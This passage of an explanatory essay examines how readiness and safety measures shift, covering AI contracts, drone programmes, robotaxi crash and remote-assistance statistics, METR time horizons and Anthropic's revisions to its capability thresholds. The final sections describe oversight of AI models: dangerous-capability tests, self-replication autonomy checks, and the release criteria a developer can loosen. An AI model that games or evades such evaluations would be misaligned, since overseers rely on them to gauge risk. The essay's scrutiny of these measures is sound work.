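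A panel is better than a board that judges its own company. But the public announcement did not include a test for the panel to apply, so the experts might have had to write the definition themselves, after OpenAI had made its claim and when a lot of money depended on the answer. OpenAI's leaders also doubted that there would be a clear moment to verify. Altman said in the livestream that the term AGI had become "hugely overloaded", and Pachocki expected people to look back and say that AGI had happened over several years.

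In April 2026 the companies removed much of the difficulty by changing the contract again. OpenAI's revenue share payments now continue through 2030 regardless of its technological progress, up to a total cap, so the companies no longer need to agree on what AGI is to know how long the payments last. Substituting a date only works for a contract, where both sides can agree to it, and would not help a regulator who needs to know whether a system is dangerous.

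### Replicator: a number and a date

The US Department of Defense gave its Replicator programme a much clearer goal. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced that the military would field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems, in more than one domain, within 18 to 24 months, that is, by August 2025. The systems were to be "attritable", or cheap enough that commanders can accept losing them.

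The goal of fielding "multiple thousands" of systems had no exact lower limit, and a system could count as fielded when the factory delivered it or only when a unit could use it. The department also kept some of the systems it chose secret, which made it hard for outsiders to count them. In September 2024 the department still described the programme as on track.

Press reports after the deadline said that hundreds of systems had been delivered. That falls short of any reasonable reading of "multiple thousands", so Replicator missed its target. People could see this without access to the department's data or a debate about what the words meant. By then the department was moving the work to a new organisation, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

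Defenders of the programme can point to another of Hicks's initial aims, learning how to buy and field new technology quickly and then repeating the process. Replicator may have succeeded at this, since the military got some drones into service faster than usual. But Hicks gave no number for that aim, so three years later people can still argue about whether the programme achieved it.

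## Narrower operating conditions and remote human help

Replicator's target was a count of systems, but measures of self-driving cars are more often rates, such as failures per 10,000 miles. A company can improve a rate without improving its cars by no longer driving on the hardest roads, or by having people help the cars remotely and not counting that help.

### Dropping the hardest roads

Suppose a robotaxi fleet drives on three types of road, and its software fails at a fixed rate on each. A failure here means that a car gets stuck and somebody has to fetch it. The fleet's overall failure rate R is a weighted average:

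R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃

Each r is the failure rate on one type of road, and each w is that type's share of the fleet's miles. The company can lower R by changing the shares, even if every r stays the same.

| Type of road | Failures per 10,000 miles | Share of miles in spring | Share after leaving the old town | Share after moving cars to the suburbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suburbs | 1 | 50% | 58.8% | 80% |
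| City centre | 5 | 35% | 41.2% | 15% |
| Old town | 20 | 15% | 0% | 5% |
| **Whole fleet** | | **5.25** | **2.65** | **2.55** |

In spring the old town accounts for 15% of the miles but 3 of the 5.25 failures. If the company leaves the old town, the rate falls to (5.25 − 3) / 0.85, or about 2.65. The company can then announce that it has halved its failure rate, although the software is the same.

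In the last column, the company has sent more of its cars to the suburbs. This change is harder to detect because the company still serves all three areas and its list of permitted roads is the same.

The same arithmetic can also hide progress. Suppose the company leaves the old town, improves its software so that failures fall by 20% on every type of road, and then returns to its spring routes. Its overall failure rate will rise from 2.65 to 4.2, and it will seem to be getting worse. Anyone who has the rate for each type of road can avoid both mistakes by applying the same shares to both periods.

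The company still followed good safety practice by withdrawing its cars from the old town, where they fail 20 times as often as in the suburbs. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard that defines the levels of automation, treats such limits as a normal part of a design. One of its examples is a vehicle that operates only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. Brooks recalls that Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, used to shut down its San Francisco service at any hint of fog. This annoyed him as a passenger, but it was a reasonable precaution.

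The 2.65 figure is accurate for the roads it covers. It is misleading only if people apply it to the whole city or the company presents the fall from 5.25 as a software improvement.

### How remote assistance works

The company could also stay in the old town and hire people to help the cars when they get stuck. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere advises the vehicle, which keeps driving itself.

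The process starts when the driving software sends a request. In SAE International's definition, the trigger is a situation that the software "cannot manage", such as roadworks that block its path. Companies can set the trigger lower. Waymo says its cars send requests in ambiguous situations even when the software could confidently proceed. It explained this in a letter to Senator Edward Markey, who questioned seven companies about their remote staff in February 2026. Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks, also replied.

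An available worker then looks at the scene. Waymo's staff get live and recorded views from the car's cameras and a 3D map of what its sensors detect, according to TechYes' *Waymo san francisco power outage*. Staff at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, can also see the software's planned next move.

Some requests are as simple as checking whether a car is clean. In others, the worker confirms that the car can go ahead or suggests a path around an obstacle. At Motional, another robotaxi developer, a worker can approve the software's plan or propose a different one, such as two lane changes in a row to get past a blocked pick-up area.

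Finally, the software checks the advice against what its sensors detect and either follows or rejects it. Waymo says the whole exchange takes seconds on average, and that its software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers.

Remote advice can affect safety even when nobody is driving remotely. All seven companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. But *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Markey's office, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information.

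In remote driving, by contrast, the distant person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for the standard, illustrates the difference in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). In her example, a double-parked vehicle blocks a driverless car, which can get past only by crossing into the oncoming lane. The car is Level 3 if someone steers it past with a joystick, but Level 4 if someone sends it instructions and it makes the manoeuvre itself.

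BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines remote driving more broadly. Its definition includes monitoring the road "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention", so a worker can count as a remote driver without touching any controls. DGITM (2024), a French government transport directorate, explains that European Union rules on fully automated vehicles let remote staff do some tasks but not drive.

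Tesla and Waymo both have tools close to the boundary. Tesla told Markey in a letter that its staff may take direct control of a car as a last resort, but only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less. They can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo's tool lets staff prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, though by February 2026 the company had used it only in training.

Tesla's tool looks like remote driving under Wendling's example. Tesla says the tool lets it move a stranded car without waiting for someone to reach it, which is a good reason both to have the tool and to report how often staff use it.

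### How often people help

None of the seven companies told Markey how often its staff step in. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, gave the best reason: the companies have no standard way to count, so their figures wouldn't be comparable. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is not material to how well its software performs. A company whose cars request confirmation whenever their software is slightly uncertain will record more requests than a reckless competitor, and might well be safer.

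This is a fair objection to ranking companies by number of requests, but Markey also asked what proportion of sessions changed the vehicle's plan. That figure would exclude requests the software resolved by itself. PlusAI already publishes the share of its truck trips that need no remote help, so disclosure is possible.

Waymo was more open about staffing. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 remote assistance workers on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drove more than 4 million miles a week. About half of Waymo's remote workers are in the Philippines.

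These numbers put a rough upper limit on how often people help. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 working hours a week, or about 10.6 seconds for each mile the fleet drives. If each answer took 30 seconds and the staff did nothing else, they could answer one request every 2.8 miles. If they spent a quarter of their time on requests, they could answer one every 11 miles.

So Waymo has too few staff to watch every car continuously. But with its current staffing, its cars could be getting help every few miles, as Brooks reports people commonly believe about robotaxis, or far less often.

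Other companies' figures are harder to interpret. According to Brooks, Cruise admitted before it closed that people were intervening "a few percent of the time". If that means 3% of driving time, it is 108 seconds per hour, which could be one long rescue or a dozen quick confirmations. Motional told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. It credits better software, which is plausible, but the share could also have fallen because other kinds of request increased. Tesla disclosed that its remote staff work in Austin and Palo Alto, but not how many there are.

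### The San Francisco power cut

A company that relies on remote staff needs enough of them for its busiest hour, and Waymo did not have enough on 20 December 2025.

A power cut across San Francisco that day affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark at major intersections, and people filmed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

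Waymo's software can handle a dark traffic light by treating the intersection as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car would sometimes request human confirmation that this was the safest choice. One Saturday, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and their requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Some cars waited, which added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and directed its cars to pull over.

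A small shortage of staff can cause long waits. Suppose ten workers can each answer two requests a minute, or 20 in total. On a normal day 12 requests arrive each minute and nobody waits long. If a power cut raises this to 25, the backlog grows by five requests every minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting and a new request takes five minutes to reach a worker.

Remote staffing for a normal day works because one car's trouble is usually unrelated to another's. A power cut causes trouble for many cars at once, and the stopped cars can then get in each other's way. Stanford CIS, a law school centre, published a commentary noting that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff might have had to free particular cars first, which is hard if they handle each car separately.

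The delays affected emergency services. According to a summary of a later city hearing from San Francisco's transportation authority, SFCTA, at least three Waymo vehicles got in the way, holding up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. Waymo apologised at the hearing and said the surge had also slowed its answers on the hotline for first responders.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. That diagnosis seems right, but it does not make the cars any more ready. If the cars need a prompt answer from a person to keep moving, a readiness test should also cover the number of people on duty. The problem would not have shown up in an average over ordinary days.

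Waymo responded by changing the software to give cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed "more decisively". This should reduce the number of confirmation requests, which Waymo had introduced as a precaution in its early days. But the rate of human help would fall by the same amount whether the cars had become better at crossing dark intersections or Waymo had only removed a check. Crash and near-miss records from the next large power cut would be better evidence of whether the cars had improved.

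### Whether a Level 4 car may ask for help

Brooks argues that remote help "is not what level 4 promises". He writes that a robotaxi looks like Level 4 to an outside observer but is "somewhat less than that in reality".

The 2021 standard contradicts him. It defines remote assistance as advice that helps a driverless vehicle continue its trip, and both of its examples involve Level 4 vehicles. In one, a vehicle cannot get around roadworks, and a person gives it a new path. In the other, a vehicle stops for an object in its lane, and a person sees through its cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed.

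Brooks could reply that he made his predictions in January 2018, before SAE International added its terms for remote support in 2021. Wendling calls the addition one of the more important changes in the 2021 edition, and says the distinction between assistance and remote driving mattered particularly to companies developing driverless vehicles for limited urban areas. These companies therefore had a commercial interest in a definition that let them keep the Level 4 label.

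That justifies looking closely at the change, but it does not show that SAE International relaxed the requirements. Level 4 concerns who drives and who brings the vehicle to a safe stop when something goes wrong. A person who identifies an empty bag does neither. The latest revision, SAE International's *SAE J3016 (SEP2026)* (2026), summarises Level 4 as automated driving under defined conditions, "with human driving not needed to mitigate risk". AVSC (2026), an industry group, describes remote assistance as an important function even for Level 5 vehicles.

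Still, Brooks is right that Level 4 guarantees less than many people assume. Under the 2021 standard, a Level 4 vehicle must be able to stop on its own, but it can do so in its current path of travel. A car that stopped in a San Francisco street and waited for an answer could have met that requirement while it blocked an ambulance. In principle, a car could stop and ask for advice on every block and still be Level 4.

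So a city or an investor cannot tell from a fleet's labeled level of automation how much human work the fleet needs. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether robotaxi companies make money.

### The supervision of Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla changed its human supervision and operating conditions within 15 months. Its public descriptions of the service did not always make clear who was supervising the cars.

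Tesla's service began in Austin in June 2025 with a company employee in the front passenger seat. Brooks reports that this person sometimes had to move to the driver's seat, after which the car was an ordinary Tesla with a driver. The rides showed that the cars could carry passengers with nobody behind the wheel while an employee watched, but not that they could do so safely without the employee. Yet in its March 2026 letter to Markey, Tesla wrote that it had operated a "fully autonomous" service in Austin since June 2025.

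Tesla could reply that, under the SAE standard, having an employee on board does not change a car's level. But "has operated a fully autonomous service" sounds like a report of what happened, and most people would take it to mean that no employee was in the car ready to intervene.

In January 2026 Tesla began giving some rides in Austin with, in Musk's words, "no safety monitor in the car". Other vehicles followed these cars. Someone in a following vehicle could have been watching for trouble, so the empty front seats did not show that the cars were unsupervised.

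Outsiders were still cautious in August, when Bonk (2026) wrote in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that "it looks like" the Austin fleet was operating fully autonomously. Tesla had been describing the fleet that way for 14 months.

On 3 September Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven one million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) reports that the company had by then removed human monitors from most of its operations outside the San Francisco Bay Area, where California's permit rules still required them. The driverless service covered Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa.

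This is much stronger evidence than the earlier announcements. On the same day, Tesla opened public rides in Austin in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, so no employee on board could drive it in the usual way. Tesla's total is still less than 1% of Waymo's. "Unsupervised" rides can also involve human help, since Tesla's remote staff answer requests and can move a stuck car.

Tesla has not broken the million miles down by city. If its count includes rides with a following vehicle, some of those miles had more supervision than the word suggests.

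The service also cut its hours, closing at 10 p.m. by early September after running from 6 a.m. to 2 a.m. for much of the previous year. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote that 24-hour service would arrive in the "next month or so", once new software was ready. Keeping driverless cars off the road late at night until the software improves is a sensible precaution, and passengers can see what the opening hours are.

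However, the shorter hours make the service's record harder to compare over time. If late-night driving is riskier than daytime driving, incidents per mile could fall when the service starts closing at 10 p.m., even if the software doesn't change. Removing the monitors could raise the rate. To separate these effects, Tesla would have to publish its miles and incidents by city, time of day and type of supervision.

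## Changing what counts as a failure and what it is compared with

Even if Tesla published its incidents by city and hour, it would still have to decide what counts as an incident. If another driver taps a robotaxi's bumper at a red light, that is a crash under some definitions but not others. The same fleet can look safer or more dangerous than human drivers depending on the definition used and on which human drivers it is compared with.

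### Disengagements in California

For years, companies testing self-driving cars in California had to report to the state how many miles they drove and how often the system or the safety driver switched off the automated driving, which is called a disengagement. People used miles per disengagement to informally rank which company was closest to ready.

The definition left companies a lot of discretion. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a deactivation counted if the technology had failed or if "the safe operation of the vehicle" required it, and the company had to judge what safety required. If safety drivers took over 100 times in 100,000 miles, and engineers who replayed the events in simulation concluded that the car would have coped in 90 of them, the company could defend reporting either 1,000 or 10,000 miles per disengagement.

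Developers complained that the measure made cautious testing look worse. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), commenters wanted to stop the over-reporting of routine deactivations unrelated to safety. Critics of the industry worried instead that a company could improve its figure by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, which makes testing more dangerous. Both complaints seem right, because the figure depends on the drivers' instructions as well as on the software. The measure also can't be used to judge a service with no safety driver.

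The California DMV agreed that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and dropped them from the rules it adopted in April 2026. Companies must now report a test driver's takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. According to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, they must also report hard braking and vehicle immobilisations. The immobilisation rule applies only to driverless vehicles and would be relevant to an event like the San Francisco power cut.

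The new measure also has a weakness. If a car misjudges a gap in traffic and the driver grabs the wheel, the software may have worked exactly as designed, so a company could reasonably decide that nothing malfunctioned and leave the takeover out. The hard-braking reports might catch some of these cases.

The change also makes it harder to follow a company's progress. The last disengagement reports before the new rules covered more than 9 million test miles and came out in February 2026 (California DMV, 2026). If a company reported 200 disengagements then and reports 10 system failures next time, its software may be no better. Readers could have seen how much of such a fall came from the new definition if companies had reported both numbers for a year.

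### The federal crash record

US regulators have also changed what counts as a crash, although a crash seems easier to define than a disengagement. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA) Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. At first, this included any physical contact, and one company reported that its car had scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

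NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025. Companies no longer have to report a crash that caused only property damage under $1,000, according to ASA (2025), a trade association for repair shops. They still have to report a crash if it killed somebody or sent them to hospital, if an airbag deployed, if a vehicle needed towing, or if the car struck a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) adds that the deadline for the most urgent reports went from one day to five.

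NHTSA wanted to simplify reporting and focus on the information most critical to safety. Its chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, said the aim was to "spend less time on unnecessary process while still advancing safety" (quoted in FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations*, 2025). Consumer Reports (2025) acknowledged that NHTSA was trying to improve the programme but objected that it had dropped some reports while doing little about companies that under-report.

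The crashes dropped from the record were mostly bumps and scrapes. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged 78% to be less severe than what a reasonable person would report to the police. The $1,000 limit won't exclude exactly those crashes, because a light touch can break an expensive sensor. Still, the number of reported crashes could fall a lot without any change in how the cars drive.

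Most researchers who compare robotaxis with human drivers would welcome this change, since records of human crashes also leave out minor bumps. IIHS (2026) told NHTSA that it was still unclear whether the new reports match police data. It also asked NHTSA to require every fleet to report its monthly mileage, which would help more than any new definition of a crash. Without mileage, nobody can tell whether a company has few crashes because it drives safely or because it drives few miles.

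Towing shows how a definition that works for ordinary cars can fail for robotaxis. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) counted 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. The automated car is usually hit while standing still, so it should suffer less damage. But a robotaxi company will tow any car that can't resume driving itself, even if a person could have driven it.

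The rule for counting tows affects which crashes look like a robotaxi problem. If any tow makes a crash serious, sideswipes between vehicles travelling the same way make up 2.2 times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers, but the ratio is 0.34 if only a tow of the other vehicle counts. By subtraction from Jang's totals, the share of crashes with a tow, an airbag deployment or a significant injury rose from 29% in 2021–2024 to 50% in 2025–2026. Without tows, the share rose only from 12% to 13%.

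### One fleet, several crash rates

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and that they were in 797 federally reported crashes in six months. Both numbers can be correct, but they give very different impressions. The first compares injury crashes with a human rate, and the second is a raw count in which a crash with minor damage can count the same as one with a serious injury.

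The IIHS study gives enough detail to calculate what difference the definition makes. Its data cover about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver between 2021 and 2024 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. For human drivers, Teoh and colleagues used crashes that police recorded in the same urban areas and years, and left out freeways because Waymo's driverless cars didn't use them then.

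They also had to remove the robotaxi crashes that would not have been reported to the police if a person had been driving. For each report, they asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about the crash if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the cases they disagreed on.

| Waymo crashes included | Number | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
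|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reported crashes | 372 | 7.4 | 4.06 (police-reported) | 83% higher |
| Would or might go to the police | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 (police-reported) | 68% lower |
| Would clearly go to the police | 25 | 0.50 | 4.06 (police-reported) | 88% lower |
| As in the second row, with an injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 (police-reported) | 81% lower |

Teoh and colleagues published the second and fourth comparisons, and the other two can be calculated from their counts. The first row is unfair to Waymo because it compares all of Waymo's crashes, however minor, with only the police-reported crashes of human drivers. *Rise of the machines* cites an estimate that more than half of US crashes are never reported to the police. On that estimate, the full human rate would be above 8 crashes per million miles, slightly higher than Waymo's 7.4.

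The main result is a crash rate 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The interval accounts for chance but not for the researchers' judgement about which crashes belong in the comparison. They cautiously included the doubtful cases, which more than doubled Waymo's count. But they knew they were reading about robotaxis, and the companies had written the reports.

Jang had an AI model apply a written version of the same test, and it classed 26.8% of crashes as ones that would or might be reported to the police, compared with 21.6% in the IIHS study. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, its crash rate would still be about 61% lower than the human rate.

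### Which human drivers

Waymo's advantage over human drivers also depends on the city. In the IIHS study, its crash rate was 76% lower than theirs in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two Waymo crashes.

The San Francisco figure may reflect the comparator as much as the cars. Waymo drove mostly in the city itself, while the human rate covers a much larger urban area that includes Oakland. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, report that when the company began commercial service there, its cars moved to denser streets, where the expected human crash rate was more than 30% above the county's average. If people on the streets Waymo uses crashed 30% more often than the IIHS figure for human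 drivers, Waymo's advantage in San Francisco would be 50% rather than 35%.

A company benefits from a riskier human benchmark, but the argument for one is sound, because a fleet that moves to harder roads should be compared with human drivers on those roads.

Waymo's latest journal comparison covers 56.7 million driverless miles. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) calculated human crash rates from police-reported crashes and state mileage figures, and compared eleven types of crash separately. They found the largest reduction in crashes between vehicles at intersections. To account for human crashes that are never reported, they added an estimate of their number and also compared outcomes that rarely go unreported, such as airbag deployments.

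The choice of outcome also matters in Waymo's own studies. The company's earlier paper, based on 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes but only 55% fewer police-reported ones. Each figure is a fair measure of a different outcome, so a company that had promised "half as many crashes" without saying which kind could have picked the larger reduction afterwards.

Waymo also publishes running totals on its website. Through March 2026, it reported 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment than the benchmark and 94% fewer with a serious injury or worse. The second figure means about three crashes, compared with 50 in the benchmark. That is a large difference, but a percentage based on three crashes can still change quite a bit. By June, the total had reached 271 million miles and the reduction in serious-injury crashes was 95%.

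Some critics of these comparisons argue that the average human driver is too easy to beat. The human figures include drunk drivers, people looking at their phones and cars too old to have automatic emergency braking, so a new car full of sensors might do better even if its driving software were ordinary. Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human safety bar "way too low" in its headline about the IIHS study.

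Teoh and colleagues accept part of this. They write that a crash rate below the human average doesn't make a fleet "safe", and that it is legitimate to compare the fleet either with how people actually drive or with how well a person could drive. The right comparison depends on the claim. A city that wants to know whether robotaxis will reduce injuries should compare them with the drivers now on its streets, including drunk ones. The average driver is the wrong comparison if a company claims that its software drives better than a careful person in a modern car.

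Philip Koopman, the safety expert who criticised Waymo's handling of the power cut, objects to the totals for another reason. According to Infobae, he thinks dashboards like Waymo's can serve as public relations, playing down unusual failures and embarrassing traffic jams. His concern is reasonable, because a car that blocks an ambulance without touching it adds nothing to a crash rate. The crash figures aren't wrong for that reason, but obstruction should be measured as well.

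Driverless-car crashes injure people less often partly because many of the cars are empty. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS study's police-reportable crashes had nobody inside. Jang found that 28% of the driverless-car crashes he compared injured someone, against 66% of the human-driven ones. When he counted only occupied driverless cars, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap.

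Whether to adjust for this also depends on the claim. An empty car that crashes injures fewer people, which benefits the public if it replaces an occupied car, but fewer injuries aren't evidence of better driving. The benefit could disappear if robotaxis add a lot of empty miles to the roads.

### Tesla's safety reports

Tesla's customers have to supervise its software, so its safety reports compare a person plus software with a person driving alone. Waymo's driverless miles have nobody behind the wheel, so the two companies' figures measure different things. A Tesla driver who prevents a crash by taking over improves the software's record.

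The definition of a crash is different too. Tesla mainly measures the distance driven between crashes severe enough to deploy an airbag or another restraint. It counts a crash if the software was on at any time in the last five seconds, which sensibly includes cases where the software switched off just before impact. But for years Tesla compared this distance with a national average based on police-reported crashes, and in many of those no airbag deploys. That comparison would make Teslas look safer than other cars even if they crashed just as often.

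The roads were also different. People used Tesla's Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, while the national average covers both. Suppose drivers crash 0.5 times per million miles on highways and 2 times in cities, and a driver-assistance system has no effect on either rate. Suppose also that 80% of the miles driven with the system are on highways, but only 30% of the miles driven without it. The crash rate will be 0.8 with the system and 1.55 without it, so the system will seem to prevent almost half of all crashes.

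Tesla has since published separate figures for highways and other roads, and it also compares its software with Teslas that people drive themselves. The cars on both sides are similarly new, which answers one objection to Waymo's method. But the comparison doesn't account for drivers choosing when to use the software. If they turn it off in heavy rain or at a confusing junction, the hardest miles are counted as manual driving. Waymo's software, by contrast, has to drive every mile of a driverless trip.

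Neither company's method suits every purpose, but Waymo's is much more informative about whether a car is ready to drive alone. Waymo also publishes its mileage and crash data in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the calculation, as IIHS largely did.

### The RAVE checklist

Researchers have tried to agree on how to make such comparisons. In January 2024, experts from industry, insurance and universities met in Washington, and a smaller group then wrote the Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE) checklist. *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen recommendations on study quality, transparency and the interpretation of results.

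The first recommendation, which covers most of the problems above, is that researchers should make sure the crashes and the mileage are compatible on both sides. They shouldn't compare minor scrapes with police-reported crashes, or city streets with freeways. Where they can't remove a bias, they should test how much it matters or choose the assumption that makes the automated system look worse. IIHS did the latter when it counted doubtful crashes against Waymo.

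Other recommendations are that researchers quantify their uncertainty, describe the fleet they studied and avoid applying one company's results to another. Researchers should also be careful when using minor crashes to draw conclusions about serious ones, because the two often have different causes. For example, a low rate of bumper taps is poor evidence about deaths.

Seven of the fifteen authors worked for companies that develop self-driving vehicles, including four at Waymo, and two worked for IIHS, so the same people helped write the recommendations and carried out some of the main studies that follow them. The recommendations are mostly ordinary good practice, and several make it harder to make a fleet look safer than it is. But they deliberately don't prescribe which data or methods to use, so researchers could follow the checklist and still choose between reporting a 55% reduction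 and an 80% one.

None of the fifteen asks researchers to publish their choice of outcome and comparator before they see the results. *Building Scientific Consensus*, a paper by Waymo's researchers, recommends publishing benchmarks in advance and justifying the period a study covers. This would keep Waymo from choosing a benchmark that suits its results, and from being suspected of doing so.

### Required reliability and METR's time horizons

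A readiness criterion also needs a minimum success rate, and a small change in that rate can have a large effect. METR's time horizons are the clearest example.

METR first has skilled people do a set of software tasks and records how long they take. It then has an AI model attempt each task several times. The model usually succeeds on short tasks and fails on long ones, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to its success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as:

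p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h / 4^(1/b).

In METR's 2025 paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, had a 50% horizon of just under an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which gives a b of about 1.

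| Required success rate | Longest task, if b = 1 and the 50% horizon is one hour |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60 minutes |
| 80% | 15 minutes |
| 90% | Under 7 minutes |
| 99% | About 36 seconds |

The last row is approximate. At such high success rates, a few broken or ambiguous tasks can decide the result, and the fitted curve may not have the right shape so far from its midpoint. This is a good reason for METR to lead with the 50% figure, which the data estimate more precisely. But someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised will usually care more about the higher rates.

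Models have become far more capable since then, but the required success rate still matters a lot. For OpenAI's agents, raising it from nearly 50% to Naam's 80% cut the length of task they could complete from a few hours to about 16 minutes. That is a larger drop than METR found, though the tasks came from OpenAI's own research and not METR's test set.

The required success rate can change which of two models looks better. Suppose one has a 50% horizon of four hours and a b of 1, and another has a 50% horizon of three hours and a b of 2. The first is ahead at 50%, but at 80% its horizon is one hour and the second's is an hour and a half.

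METR publishes time horizons at both 50% and 80% success rates, so anyone can pick the rate that suits their purpose and follow it from model to model. The gap between the two horizons is therefore not metric drift. It would be drift if a developer promised an agent that could handle day-long tasks 80% of the time and then, after seeing the results, announced success based on the 50% horizon.

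## How AI developers revise their own safety thresholds

AI developers set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping people make biological weapons, in their own safety policies. They also test their own models against these thresholds and decide when to revise them. A model that reaches a threshold needs more expensive safeguards, so the developer would usually rather its model stayed below it. A company that promises an agent for day-long tasks has the opposite incentive, because it wants its model to reach the threshold for that ability.

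### Two ways to make release easier

Anthropic (2023), which develops the Claude models, published the first such policy and called it the Responsible Scaling Policy. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from that May, staff first checked whether a new model was notably more capable than the last one they had fully tested. If it was, they tested it for dangerous abilities without its safety training in effect, since an attacker might get around that training. They then had to argue that the model was unlikely to reach any threshold. If they couldn't, Anthropic would treat the model as having reached that threshold and would have to meet a higher standard of safeguards. The chief executive and a designated officer made the decisions about thresholds and safeguards, and told the board before going ahead.

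So the company could release a model if either of these held:

ability < capability threshold, or safeguards ≥ required safeguards

A company can make a model easier to release by raising the capability threshold in its safety policy or by lowering the safeguards required above it. Suppose the policy requires filters that block 99% of harmful requests for any model that can guide a beginner through more than 30% of the steps in making a weapon. The company's model can guide a beginner through 40%, and its filters block 95% of harmful requests, so the company can't release it. If the company raises the threshold to 50% or lowers the filter requirement to 90%, it can release the same model with the same filters.

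Real policies rarely contain numbers like these, which makes such changes harder to spot.

### The 50% autonomy test

Anthropic's first policy required the third level of safeguards, called ASL-3, for any model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic defined those early signs as a "50% aggregate success rate" on tasks listed in an appendix. It also committed to pause training if a model's abilities advanced faster than its safeguards.

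The number was somewhat provisional, since Anthropic called its five tasks placeholders in the appendix and said they would almost certainly change. It said it wanted tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

After testing Claude 3 in 2024, Anthropic described the 50% mark as a "yellow line", and one critic argued that the company had reduced the actual threshold to a warning. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy replied that "yellow line" was only the company's term for the score above which it could no longer rule out the dangerous ability, and that stronger safeguards were due at that point anyway. The critic withdrew the accusation after another reader examined the appendix's wording.

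The 2023 text supports both readings. Its definition of an ASL-3 model includes the 50% figure, but Anthropic also wrote that it had designed its tests to trigger slightly below the level of ability it was concerned about.

The Claude 3 test was more cautious than the most natural reading of "50% aggregate success". According to IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of company policies with government guidance, the model would cross the threshold if it passed half the tasks, and it needed only one success in ten attempts to pass a task. With five tasks, three successes in 50 attempts, or 6%, could be enough. A model below the threshold could pass at most two tasks, so it could succeed in at most 40% of attempts.

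But Anthropic later stopped using the placeholder tasks and acknowledged that people could read the old policy as requiring an update first. Outsiders couldn't tell whether using new tasks changed the threshold, because the policy didn't specify whether the 50% referred to those five tasks or to any tasks of similar difficulty.

### The entry-level researcher

Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024. The autonomy test became a "checkpoint", so a model that passed it would get more testing but would no longer automatically need stronger safeguards. Anthropic also added a threshold for AI research. A model would reach it if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, or dramatically speed up the growth of AI systems, to roughly a thousandfold in a year.

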